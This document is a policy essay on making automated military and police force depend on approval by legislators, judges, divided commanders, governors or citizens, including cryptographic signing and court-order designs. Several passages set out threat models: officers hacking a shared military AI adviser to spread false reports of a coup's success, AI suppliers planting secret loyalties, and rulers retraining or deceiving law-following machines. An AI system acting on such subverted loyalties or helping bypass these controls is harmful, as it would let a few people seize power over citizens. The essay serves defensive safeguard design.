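The defense bill for fiscal 2027 was still not law in early December 2026. The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, with Democrats objecting to the war with Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Staff began reconciling the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in September anyway. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that enactment remained likely, though the senior Democrat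 on the House committee was unsure whether President Trump would sign. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that by 2 December party leaders were considering joining the defense bill to a government funding bill. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that negotiators might release the final text within days.

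Until they do, outsiders cannot know which of the AI provisions have survived. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could start again with stronger provisions, but they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Why approval is stronger than disapproval

Congress can control a deployment either by requiring its own approval or by reserving a right to disapprove. These methods give very different results when the president and Congress disagree.

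Under a disapproval rule, the machines keep operating unless Congress passes a joint resolution to stop them. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone is present. The president can therefore keep the force operating with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. Under an approval rule, the machines cannot operate until a majority in each chamber votes to allow it, so they stay inactive if Congress does nothing. Either 218 representatives or 51 senators can block the president by voting no, and there is no resolution for him to veto.

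In 2019, Congress tried and failed to end a national emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The law allowed Congress to end the emergency by joint resolution, and the House voted to do so by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 short of two-thirds. If the emergency had needed Congress's approval, it would have lapsed, because majorities in both chambers opposed it. The law had originally let the two chambers end an emergency without the president's signature, but Congress changed that after *Chadha*.

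John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that, for the same reason, he prefers an affirmative vote when AI could kill civilians. The Gillibrand bill's joint resolution follows this model, but its fast track limits debate to ten hours. Under ordinary Senate rules, 41 senators can block most measures by refusing to end debate. The limit removes that power, so a governing party with a bare majority in both chambers could approve a weapon alone.

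Approval also fails as a safeguard when legislators are frightened. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorized force against those responsible, with one dissenting vote, and presidents were still relying on that resolution two decades later. A domestic authorization should specify where it applies and when it ends, so that nobody can extend its use in the same way.

An approval rule is a law, so to create one Congress needs either the president's consent or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. It needs this only once, whereas under a disapproval rule it needs two-thirds every time it wants to block a deployment the president supports.

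### Turning a vote into signatures

All of these rules depend on officials obeying the vote. The Gillibrand bill's section-by-section analysis describes no technical lock, and the Coons and Reed bill calls only for a way to turn off systems that misbehave. Nobody appears to have built a weapon that checks for a legislature's consent before it will work. The Government Publishing Office digitally signs electronic copies of bills and laws so readers can tell whether someone has altered a file, but no machine requires that signature to operate.

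The simplest design would give keys to the presiding officers. The Speaker of the House and the presiding officer of the Senate already sign each bill that Congress passes, and since 1892 the courts have accepted their signatures as proof of passage. In 2006, because of a clerk's error, the House voted on a budget bill that allowed Medicare to rent certain equipment for 36 months, while the Senate's version allowed 13. The officers and the president signed the Senate's version even though the House had not passed it, and the courts accepted the signatures without examining the House's vote.

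For armed machines, a mistake like this could put the wrong district inside the boundary. The chambers could avoid this by each voting on a hash of the text. If the two hashes differed, the machines would stay locked. A resolution would also need a numerical annex listing coordinates, serial numbers, types of force and times, because a drone can't interpret a phrase such as "where necessary to restore order". The hash would have to cover both the annex and the prose.

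Presiding officers usually belong to the majority, however, and two people are easy to threaten. Members could instead sign individually, so that the machines count the votes themselves. In a common modern scheme a signature takes 64 bytes, so a House majority of 218 would add only about 14 kilobytes to a token. The token would also record who voted for force, as a roll call does now. But all 435 members would have to look after a signing device, and some would lose theirs or hand it to an assistant.

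Counting members' signatures would also let the machines check for support outside the governing party. Suppose the president's party holds 170 seats in a chamber of 300. It could reach a simple majority of 151 without any opposition votes. A two-thirds rule would require 200 votes, including at least 30 from the 130 opposition members, but a president's party with 210 seats could meet it alone. A more robust rule would require 151 signatures in total, including those of at least a third of the opposition (44 of 130, or 30 of 90 after a landslide). The software would need a list of opposition members. A president could have a few loyal members switch parties on paper or sponsor a fake opposition party, so someone the president doesn't control should fix the list at the start of each term. Fake parties that win seats in an election would still count as opposition.

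### When members cannot meet

If Yoon's force had consisted of machines that needed the Assembly's approval, he would have needed 151 members to sign, so a blockade would have gained him little. But a real emergency could also keep members from meeting. They could then sign remotely, which is a small step from the proxy voting that the US House allowed during the pandemic. Remote signing makes it harder to stop a vote by sealing a building, but also harder to notice that somebody is coercing a member at home.

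Another answer is a smaller body chosen in advance. Germany's constitution provides for a 48-member Joint Committee in case of an external attack. Two-thirds of its members come from the Bundestag in proportion to party strength, with ministers excluded, and the rest come from the Bundesrat. If the Bundestag can't meet in time, the committee can declare a state of defense by a two-thirds vote. During a state of defense, the committee itself decides whether the Bundestag is still unable to meet. A rule for automated force should also leave that decision to the committee, because a president who could make it could bypass the legislature by declaring it unable to meet.

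The threshold should also be based on the full membership. Suppose the president's party has 140 of 300 seats and the police detain 60 opposition members. If approval takes a majority of those present, 121 votes are enough and the party can supply them alone. If it takes 151 signatures regardless of who is missing, the party is still 11 short after the arrests.

A full chamber can't vote every hour, so the permission would probably need two layers. The chamber could approve a mandate for up to seven days that fixes the area, the number of drones and the most severe force allowed. A small panel of members from both sides would then sign authorization tokens that expire after a short time, such as an hour. The drones would operate only with a valid mandate and a current token. The panel could stop the operation by not signing the next token, but it could not expand the area or continue past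 the end of the mandate without another vote of the chamber.

Elections complicate this because the machines then need a new list of members. The outgoing chamber could sign the incoming chamber's keys, which would keep the president out of the process. But a majority that had just lost might refuse, and after a disputed election two groups could each claim to be the chamber. Election officials or a court would then have to certify the list, and the machines would need the certifier's keys as well.

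## Approval by a judge, and court orders that machines can check

A judge can review a government's use of force at home before or after it starts. American courts reviewed President Trump's National Guard deployments of 2025 and 2026 only after the troops had their orders. Surveillance law usually requires investigators to get a judge's approval before they start listening. Cryptographers have designed systems that would keep data locked until a judge signs. Using judges' signatures to unlock automated force is still only an idea.

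### Five days to a ruling

On 7 June 2025 Trump took command of part of the California National Guard, which normally answers to the governor, and sent it to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. He relied on a little-used statute, separate from the Insurrection Act, that lets the president take command of the Guard in an invasion, in a rebellion, or when he cannot execute the laws "with the regular forces" (Somin 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*).

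California sued on 9 June and asked for immediate relief. Judge Charles Breyer gave the government time to reply and ruled against it on 12 June. Appeals judges suspended his order within hours, then kept it suspended because they thought courts should defer heavily to the president's judgment. The troops left the city on 15 December, after Breyer issued another order. On 23 October 2026 the same three appeals judges held, by two to one, that the call-up had probably been illegal. Somin notes that this had little immediate effect because the deployment was long over.

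In Illinois, Trump called up members of the state's National Guard on 4 October 2025, and the governor of Texas sent 200 more troops. Some of the soldiers were at an immigration facility in Broadview, near Chicago, on 9 October, according to Moore and Meisel's *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump's planned National Guard deployment to Chicago* (2025). Judge April Perry blocked the deployment that day. The appeals court let the president keep command of the troops but not deploy them, and the Texans waited for weeks before going home in November, KUOW's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* reports. On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to lift Perry's block, according to Sherman's *Supreme Court keeps block on Trump's National Guard deployment* (2025). Eight days later Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, according to JURIST's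 *Trump pulls National Guard out of Chicago, Los Angeles, and Portland* (2026).

| | Los Angeles | Chicago area |
|---|---|---|
| Call-up | 7 June 2025 | 4 October 2025 |
| First ruling against it | After 5 days | After 5 days |
| During the appeal | Troops stayed in the city | Troops could not deploy |
| Deployment stopped | After 191 days | After 5 days |
| Highest ruling so far | Appeals court, after 503 days | Supreme Court, after 80 days |

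Both trial judges needed five days. The outcomes differed because the appeals judges suspended one order and left the other in force. Once troops are in a city, every delay helps the president. Breyer was being fair to the government when he gave it three days to answer, but the soldiers stayed on the streets in the meantime. If the deployment had needed his approval first, they would have stayed out during those three days.

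The evidence can also be wrong. In Portland, appeals judges suspended a ruling against the deployment partly because of data that the Justice Department later admitted were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). In Washington, D.C., an appeals court scheduled arguments for October 2026, more than 14 months after the patrols began, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court will hear arguments on Trump's National Guard deployment* (2026).

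The government may also try to avoid a ruling that would bind it next time. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the administration had wanted to drop its appeal in the Los Angeles case, and that the dissenting judge thought the court should therefore not have ruled. California's attorney general thought the administration wanted to drop the appeal to keep the option of calling up the Guard again.

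A judge who approves force in advance would still have to decide how much to defer to the president. In the Illinois case, the Justice Department said the decision lay in "the heartland of unreviewable presidential discretion", the ABA Journal reports. The judges in Los Angeles eventually asked whether the president's claim of a rebellion fell within a range of honest judgment, and decided it did not because nobody had shown them a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole. They warned that the government's looser definitions could have covered peaceful protest. Under the deferential standard of June 2025, a judge's prior approval would have been close to a formality.

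The judge can also apply only the conditions that the legislature has written. The Supreme Court's preliminary order in the Illinois case was based on the government's failure to name a law that would let the military enforce the law there, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Supreme Court keeps Trump's National Guard deployment blocked in the Chicago area*. A president who invoked the Insurrection Act could cite such a law.

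### Surveillance judges in the United States and Britain

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved secret surveillance inside the United States since 1979. The chief justice picks its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts for terms of up to seven years. For a typical wiretap, a senior security official certifies the purpose, the attorney general approves the application, and one judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target is not told and has no lawyer in the proceeding, though the court can appoint an outside expert to argue about new legal questions.

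If a judge refuses an application, the government can appeal but may not take the same application to another judge of the court. Suppose each judge would independently approve an abusive request 20 per cent of the time, the illustrative figure used earlier for key-holders. A government that could try five judges in turn would succeed 67 per cent of the time. A court that approves automated force would need the same ban.

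Britain's arrangement, known as the double lock, comes from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister decides whether to issue a warrant, for example to intercept someone's calls. The warrant takes effect only if a judicial commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, approves the decision. The commissioner considers whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles that courts apply when they review government decisions. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head commissioner to decide. Commissioners can only approve or block warrants that a minister has decided to issue, just as outside approvers can only approve or block a commander's order for drones.

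When Parliament debated the act, critics said that ordinary review principles might lead commissioners to check only whether the minister's decision was reasonable, instead of making up their own minds. The act is meant to prevent this by requiring commissioners to take enough care to protect privacy. A rule for automated force could avoid the dispute by requiring the judge to be personally satisfied that force is necessary.

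Both systems let officials act before getting approval in an emergency. The American attorney general can start a wiretap and apply to the court within seven days. In Britain a minister can issue an urgent warrant, and a commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day after that. If the minister signs on a Friday evening, the deadline is the following Wednesday. These periods are reasonable for a phone tap, but Yoon's martial law lasted six hours. If a law on automated force used either deadline, a ruler could finish the operation before a judge had to review it.

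### Why refusals are rare

The American court long had a reputation for approving applications without real scrutiny. From 1979 to 2012 it approved about 34,000 and refused about a dozen. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2013 that these figures left out most of the court's work. The government usually submits a draft first, and the court's lawyers pass on the judge's concerns. The government may then revise or withdraw the application. Over three months that year, 24.4 per cent of applications changed substantially before the court decided them.

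Later official figures show more of this. The court system's administrative office now also counts an application as denied if the government withdrew it after learning that the judge would refuse. For 2018 it reported:

- 1,318 applications
- 985 granted as submitted
- 261 modified
- 42 denied in part
- 30 denied in full

The court fully denied 2.3 per cent of the applications, but it changed or refused about a quarter of them in some way. By 2020 the number of orders based on probable cause had fallen by more than half. The annual reports of Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner likewise record few refusals among thousands of warrants, and commissioners also ask for more information before they decide.

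A low refusal rate can come from careful applicants or from a careless judge. Suppose two agencies each submit 1,000 applications to different judges, and neither judge refuses a justified one. The first agency screens its applications well, so only 10 are unjustified, and its judge refuses 9 of them. The second agency submits 90 unjustified applications, and its judge also refuses 9. Both judges have a refusal rate of 0.9 per cent, but the first approves one unjustified warrant and the second approves 81.

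Somebody has to check the applications against the underlying files to tell these cases apart. The Justice Department's inspector general did this for the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general reported in 2019 that four successive applications, all approved by judges, contained 17 significant errors or omissions. The department later conceded that it had lacked sufficient grounds for the last two. His office then reviewed 29 other applications. Four had no supporting file, and the other 25 had apparent errors or unsupported facts, though the department judged nearly all of those errors immaterial. The judges had no practical way to find the errors because they saw only what the applicant chose to send.

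Requests to use force against a crowd should be much rarer than wiretap requests. A court might receive only one every several years, so its refusal rate would be meaningless. The judge would also have less time than a judge reviewing a wiretap request, and the evidence would be just as one-sided. But a deployment against a protest need not be kept secret from the protesters, so the law could give them, or the mayor, a lawyer at the hearing.

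### Warrants that unlock data

A surveillance warrant normally works because people respect it. An investigator shows it to a phone company, an employee reads it, and the company hands over the records. *Secure Protocols for Accountable Warrant Execution*, by Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh (2014), proposes making the warrant a technical condition for reading the records. The phone company encrypts each record separately under a label, such as a phone number and a date. Several decryption authorities hold shares of the master key, much as key-holders do in Shamir's scheme, so no single person has the whole key.

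An investigator who wants one person's records asks a judge, who signs an order for particular labels. The authorities check that a valid order exists and jointly help the investigator derive keys for those labels only, without learning whose records they are. Other records stay encrypted even if the investigator has copied the whole database. Each step leaves evidence, so an auditor can later check that every key matched an order.

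*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle et al., 2018) addresses a different problem, that courts seal many surveillance orders for years. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith estimated that federal courts issued more than 30,000 sealed orders in 2006. In the proposed system, a judge who signs an order posts a commitment on a public ledger. The commitment hides the order's contents but prevents the judge from changing them later. The police post a commitment for their request to a company, and the company posts one for its reply. They add zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could show that the police requested data on no more accounts than the judge allowed. The courts can also jointly compute and publish totals while keeping each judge's figures secret.

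This system mainly exposes abuse after it happens. A company could refuse any request that has no matching entry on the ledger, but someone who bypassed the system would leave no record there.

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) presents designs meant to give police access to encrypted messages without also allowing mass surveillance by an operator who abuses the system or a thief who steals the keys. A warrant has to appear on a public ledger before it can unlock any messages, so nobody can use it in complete secrecy. One design gives access only to messages encrypted after the warrant becomes active. The other also opens older messages, but it needs much stronger and less practical cryptographic assumptions because every message has to be openable in principle from the day someone sends it.

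### If the warrant released force

If a judge had to approve the use of armed drones against a crowd, the judge would have to renew the order often, using up-to-date information, because the crowd might double in size or go home while the judge was reading the request. A warrant for data doesn't have this problem, because it can name an account, and the old messages in that account will be the same next week.

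Encrypted records are unreadable without the key, even if a thief copies them. A gun can't be encrypted, however, so anyone who can replace a drone's software can remove the requirement for a judge's approval. Engineers could partly prevent this by encrypting the drone's targeting software and letting the court release the key. But the government may have an unencrypted copy of the software, and a technician might extract the key once a drone has it.

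Publication would also work well for drone orders. A drone could be designed to unlock only with proof that the order is on a public ledger, which would make a secret deployment impossible without tampering. Designers of surveillance systems have to hide an order's contents from the target, but the public could read most of a drone order. Details that would endanger somebody, such as the position of officers, could stay sealed until the operation ended. If a ruler shut down every copy of the ledger, the drones would stay locked. The ledger still needs protection because a ruler who controlled it could post a fake entry, although that entry would also need a matching signature from the judge.

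An appeal can produce conflicting court orders. If a fleet had needed a federal court's signature to deploy in June 2025, its software would have needed a rule for which court's order to follow. Engineers could program it so that an appeals court's order overrides a trial court's. Under that rule, the machines might have unlocked within hours of Breyer's refusal, since the appeals judges suspended his order the same day. It would be safer to keep the machines locked during an appeal unless the higher court had examined the evidence and approved the deployment itself.

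Surveillance and lethal force differ most when the judge has made a mistake. A court that finds a wiretap unlawful can keep the recording out of a trial, and a British commissioner who refuses an urgent warrant can order officials to destroy what they collected. These remedies don't restore the person's privacy, but they limit the damage. If a drone kills a protester, a court can award damages to the family and perhaps send an official to prison, but it can do nothing for the protester. Surveillance law can accept some wrong approvals because later review reduces the harm. An approval rule for lethal force has to prevent them, so it should require stronger evidence and more than one judge. If three judges each wrongly approve 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will do so in 0.8 per cent of cases. The rate would be higher if they all read the same one-sided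 file.

### Machines that apply the law themselves

Some researchers want the machine to assess whether an order is legal. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The agents should be loyal to the people who instruct them, but only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that without this limit, "AI henchmen" would commit crimes for whoever controls them. Older proposals for building law into machines usually involved translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They would also impose legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law does on corporations.

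A law-following machine could have refused the worst orders in Seoul. The National Assembly had the power to end martial law, so an order to drag lawmakers out before they could vote was plainly unlawful. The machine would not have needed to determine whether the original decree was valid.

Los Angeles is a much harder case. Breyer thought the deployment illegal, three appeals judges unanimously thought it probably legal, and sixteen months later two of those three thought it probably illegal. It is hard to say what a law-following drone should have done in the meantime. It would have deployed if it followed the higher court's latest ruling, but if it refused whenever serious lawyers disagreed, it would have stayed in its depot and human soldiers or police would have had to go instead. Refusing when lawyers disagree seems better for lethal force, because a wrong refusal leaves people other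 options. But some lawyer will always think a commander's response to a real rebellion is illegal, so the rule would need a threshold for how much doubt is too much. Forethought lists related open questions: which laws the systems should follow, how they should judge whether an action would probably break one, and where the law should require them to do so.

A simpler rule would need less legal judgment. Forethought tentatively suggests a strict ban on AI weapons firing on citizens at home. Fully autonomous weapons could then operate only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, and the human army alone would deal with an insurrection by citizens. Forethought warns that even this rule could have dangerous edge cases, and wants independent groups to test it thoroughly. A ruler could label protesters as foreign agents, for example. To guard against this, the weapon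 would have to determine who was a citizen, or else not fire on any person inside the country.

Law-following and multi-party authorization fail in different ways. A drone that only counts signatures will carry out an unlawful order if enough frightened people sign it, while one that only applies the law depends on the people who trained it and on the facts they let it see. If a fleet had both safeguards, a ruler who wanted an unlawful order carried out would have to get the approvals and also deceive or retrain the machines. But the machine's legal judgment should only be a reason to refuse an order. If it could replace a missing human signature, the ruler would need to corrupt only the machine.

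### A court that machines obey completely

Machines could be trained to handle ambiguous laws by predicting how the courts would rule and acting on the prediction. Forethought sees a serious danger in making machines defer fully to any committee, including a court, because the committee could then stage a coup. Today, if a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, the army would probably not support it. But if an automated army were trained to accept the court's reading of the constitution, nothing in that training would lead it to refuse.

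Forethought considers several alternatives and finds problems with all of them:

- The machine could predict what the court would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith. Forethought finds this more promising, though less well defined. Whoever trains the machine also decides what good faith looks like.
- It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules. This would give the authors too much power, since they may have had intentions that no other reader could find in the text.
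- It could judge for itself what a reasonable reading is. It might then act on a loophole that nobody had noticed, and training it to reject such loopholes requires difficult judgment calls.

Its firmest recommendation is to spend a great deal of effort and computing power before deployment looking for edge cases, including absurd and controversial ones, and to test both the machines and their written rules against them. This should help, but a real coup is likely to involve an untested legal argument, and there are few past rulings about coups from which a machine could learn to predict a court's decision.

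The objection is much weaker against a court that can only veto, as in Forethought's proposal for approval by several people. Such a court could not deploy drones itself, so to seize power it would also need the support of the commander and the other approvers.

Even a pure veto can help a coup. If armed men occupied the parliament and a majority of the supreme court supported them, the court could keep the state's drones locked during the occupation. Human police and soldiers could still respond, provided the government had kept enough of them. The legislature could also have the power to override the court's veto by two-thirds of its full membership, with members signing remotely if they couldn't meet. The president still couldn't act alone, because the override would come from the legislature and the machines would still need the other approvals.

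A veto also has the same weakness as an off-switch, because a ruler could detain the judges until the time for objecting had passed. The court should therefore have to approve the use of force against citizens, with judges on duty at night and named substitutes in other cities. The surveillance court already has a judge on duty at all times.

Judges can also yield to pressure without being detained. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces government staff with loyal AI systems and pressures the judiciary, which allows it in a controversial decision.

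## Dividing command among many officers, forces or citizens

Legislators and judges would approve force from outside the chain of command. Forethought also proposes dividing control inside it, so that no one person commands enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Low-ranking officers could each command a small group of machines, so a general could move a large force only through many human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of machines could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need approval from more people. Forethought describes each design in a few sentences and gives no numbers, so the figures below are illustrative.

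### A hundred drones per officer

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and lets each officer command at most 100. Each drone obeys only its own officer's key, so the army needs 100 officers on duty at any time. A general who wants 2,000 drones outside the parliament must persuade 20 officers, or all 100 to use the whole fleet.

Under a cap, unlike a quorum, the general's force is proportional to the number of officers who cooperate. If each officer has an independent 20 per cent chance of carrying out an abusive order, as in the earlier examples, about 20 will comply, bringing about 2,000 drones.

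| Drones the general needs | Officers who must comply | Chance that enough comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 54% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1% |

The cap on drones per officer works well against a coup that needs 3,000 drones, but hardly at all if 1,000 are enough. Lowering the cap to 10 would not help much, because if a fifth of the officers joined the coup, they would still bring roughly a fifth of the fleet. Keeping most of the drones far from the capital would probably help more.

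A cap also makes a plot harder to hide. If the general asks all 100 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of warning someone outside the plot, a warning is almost certain. If he asks only 20, the chance falls to 64 per cent, and it is lower still if he picks 20 he trusts. The army could make it harder for him to choose officers he trusts by assigning officers to groups at random and rotating them.

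The general could also dismiss officers who refuse. The cap stops him from giving their drones to a loyal officer who already has 100, but he could still promote a loyal lieutenant to take them over. A drone should therefore accept a new officer's key only after a few days, unless somebody outside the chain of command confirms the change sooner.

Dividing command slows down orders. Suppose the general phones ten colonels in turn, each colonel then phones ten officers, and every call takes two minutes. The last officer gets the order after 40 minutes, and if the crowd moves, the calls start again. A group message would be quicker, but the officers would still need time to read it and ask questions, which is partly why they are there. A single control system could redirect the whole fleet in seconds. The delay could lose a battle against a foreign army, so a state might apply the cap only at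 home. Somebody other than the general would then have to decide when it applied.

### More approvals for bigger orders

Forethought's other design avoids this delay, because the fleet moves as one once enough people have approved. A group of fifteen approvers might work to a scale like this:

- 2 approvals for up to 100 drones carrying only cameras
- 5 for up to 1,000 drones, or for any tear gas
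- 9 for up to 5,000 drones, or for any live fire
- 12 for a larger force, or for any force near the parliament, a court or a broadcaster

A ruler with eleven loyal approvers could not send any drones to the parliament, but a twelfth would give him the entire fleet. Under the cap, eleven loyal officers would give him 1,100 drones.

He could also split a large order into small ones. Ten orders for 100 camera drones each would need only two approvals apiece, but together they would put 1,000 drones over a square. The software should therefore add up everything already active in an area and apply the threshold to the total. The scale should also use things a machine can measure, such as numbers, weapons and places. If it relied on the stated purpose, an order to drag lawmakers out of their chamber could pass as an evacuation.

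Military writers have suggested similar steps for other reasons. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes sending ambiguous or high-consequence cases automatically to higher levels of review, and National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* calls for mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation. These steps would help against a faulty machine or a rash lieutenant, but they would do little to restrain a ruler, because higher-level reviewers are also closer to him.

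### What happened when rulers divided their armies

Rulers have long divided human forces to protect themselves. Political scientists use the term counterbalancing for setting up a presidential guard, secret police or militia outside the army's command. De Bruin (2018) tested the practice in *Preventing Coups d’état*, using sixteen case studies and new data on security forces across many countries. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterbalanced the army, but they were no less frequent. Creating a new force also raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

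De Bruin considered two reasons why coup attempts might fail. Commanders of separate forces rarely meet, which makes it hard to plan together. A rival force also has a reason to resist, because the new rulers may disband it. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, and the threat of resistance mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating.

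This weakens the case for a cap on drones per officer, which mainly makes coordination harder. A hundred officers in one army have the same superiors and similar careers, so few would lose their posts if a coup succeeded. Five forces with separate budgets and promotions might resist better than a hundred officers in one force. Drones have no careers to protect, so any resistance would have to come from the people who command them.

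Rival forces can also make a failed coup bloodier. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that rival armed forces make one more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. Rival drone fleets might start fighting even more readily, since neither commander would be risking soldiers' lives.

The type of force seems to matter too. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt the next year, while presidential guards and militarised police had no clear effect. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out another explanation, that rulers create new forces when they already fear a coup.

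Other researchers disagree about how well these methods work. Powell concludes in his dissertation that coup-proofing in general prevents coups, but that authoritarian leaders who do a lot of it while at high risk of a coup face more insurgencies. A coup researcher who reviewed De Bruin's book for PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, says his own work left him unimpressed with counterbalancing. Researchers may disagree partly because "preventing coups" can mean either fewer attempts or fewer successes.

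All of this evidence is about coups against a ruler. A presidential guard protects him from the army, but he can also send the guard against protesters. A rival force can restrain him only if it answers to someone else.

### A governor's key

Governors normally command the National Guards of American states, so command of the country's forces is already divided. A law could also give governors a say over automated forces by requiring their approval before any operated in their states. Neither of Forethought's papers mentions governors, but its designs could be extended this way.

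The consent would have to come from the state that receives the machines. In 2025 the governor of Texas willingly sent troops to Illinois over its governor's objection. The rule would also need a substitute for the governor in Washington, D.C., where a coup is most likely and the president commands the Guard directly. The mayor or the city council could give consent there.

A governor can also abuse power. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers to protect the students. An absolute veto for governors would have stopped Eisenhower, so Congress or a court should be able to override a governor's refusal.

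Governors once had a stronger veto. From 1952 the president generally needed their consent to order the Guard to active duty outside a national emergency. In 1985 California's governor refused to send troops to train in Honduras, and Maine's governor soon did the same. In 1986 Congress barred governors from refusing overseas duty over objections to its place, purpose, type or timing, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1990.

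### Citizens chosen by lot

Another possible extension is to require approval from ordinary people, as a jury trial does for a verdict. Officials might keep several hundred volunteers on call each week, draw twelve by public lottery when a request arrived, and require nine to approve it. A ruler couldn't appoint these people and would have little time to find and threaten them. But they would have no experience with such decisions and would have to judge the government's evidence in about an hour.

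A random panel also tends to reflect public opinion. If 40 per cent of citizens would approve anything the ruler asked for and the rest would refuse, a panel of twelve would give at least nine approvals about 1.5 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent would approve, the figure rises to 23 per cent. The panel would therefore protect a popular movement better than an unpopular minority, which may need the protection more. It would work best alongside a judge or an opposition leader.

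A public veto would let an order go ahead unless enough citizens objected. For a deployment that takes hours, it would have the same flaw as an off-switch, since a ruler could shut down the internet until the deadline passed. A veto suits slower decisions better, such as buying a fleet or redrawing a geofence. Swiss citizens can already force a referendum on most new federal laws by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Forethought raises the wider constitutional question of how voter input and the use of lethal force could run at machine speed without losing democratic values, but says it has no great answers.

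### One AI behind every commander

Dividing command achieves little if every commander relies on the same AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's military uses a single AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. They then seize the main government buildings, and nobody in the military seriously opposes them. Giving a hundred officers a hundred drones each would be no safer, because they would all receive the same false message. It would help to give officers advisers from different companies and a way to phone one another without going through any of these systems.

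The same problem arises if one program flies all the drones, because a single hidden instruction could override every officer's key. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues, for a related reason, that Directive 3000.09 should cover software that commands weapons and directs a force, as well as the individual weapons. A cap on autonomous force should limit how many machines any one program can direct, not only how many any one officer can.

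Forethought recommends buying military AI from several providers, so that subverting one would not be enough for a coup. Suppose a state has 10,000 drones, and each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of having built a secret loyalty into the drones it provides. With one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole fleet is compromised. With four suppliers of 2,500 drones each, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 19 per cent, but the chance of losing half the fleet or more falls to 1.4 per cent. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the remaining forces can defeat 2,500 hostile drones.

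The suppliers must also actually be independent of one another. Forethought warns that if they all used one AI project's systems to design their weapons, that project could subvert every fleet. Hurried designers might also reuse the same code, so that a few flaws would let a hacker into most of the machines. Forethought therefore wants several AI projects to supply the systems that design and pilot the weapons. This is difficult if one project is far ahead of the others. Even independent suppliers could all give in to pressure from the same government.

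### Leaving insurrections to human troops

Forethought tentatively proposes banning autonomous weapons from firing on citizens. This would avoid many of these problems, because a ruler would again need soldiers willing to act. But the country would have to keep enough soldiers. If automation shrank an army from 100,000 soldiers to 5,000, a ruler could handpick those 5,000, or argue with some justification that they were too few to stop a real rebellion. A ban should therefore also set a minimum number of human soldiers.

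The ban would be hard to apply in some cases. It would not protect foreign invaders or hostile machines, but citizens might fight alongside the invaders, or rebels might fly drones from within a crowd. If a region declared independence, its government would call its people foreigners while the national government called them citizens. Marking the protected territory on a map in advance would settle the case of the breakaway region, but not the other two.

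A ban on firing would also miss much of what the troops in Seoul were sent to do. Machines could block a parliament's doors without firing, or find lawmakers for human soldiers to arrest, so the ban would have to cover blocking, detaining and tracking people as well. Forethought's version applies only to fully autonomous weapons, but the ban would also have to cover remotely piloted ones, because a few loyal pilots could control many drones.

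Forethought's ban concerns military weapons, so police would need a separate one. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) argues that whether American police arm their drones depends more on manufacturers' ethics than on law. The head of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, had just said that his company was wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its products. Guariglia wants cities not to buy weaponized drones or robots, and wants limits that stop multi-purpose machines from causing harm. A ban on buying armed machines is easier to enforce than a ban on shooting citizens, because an inspector can see whether a drone carries a weapon without predicting whom it would target.

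## Whether second approvers refuse

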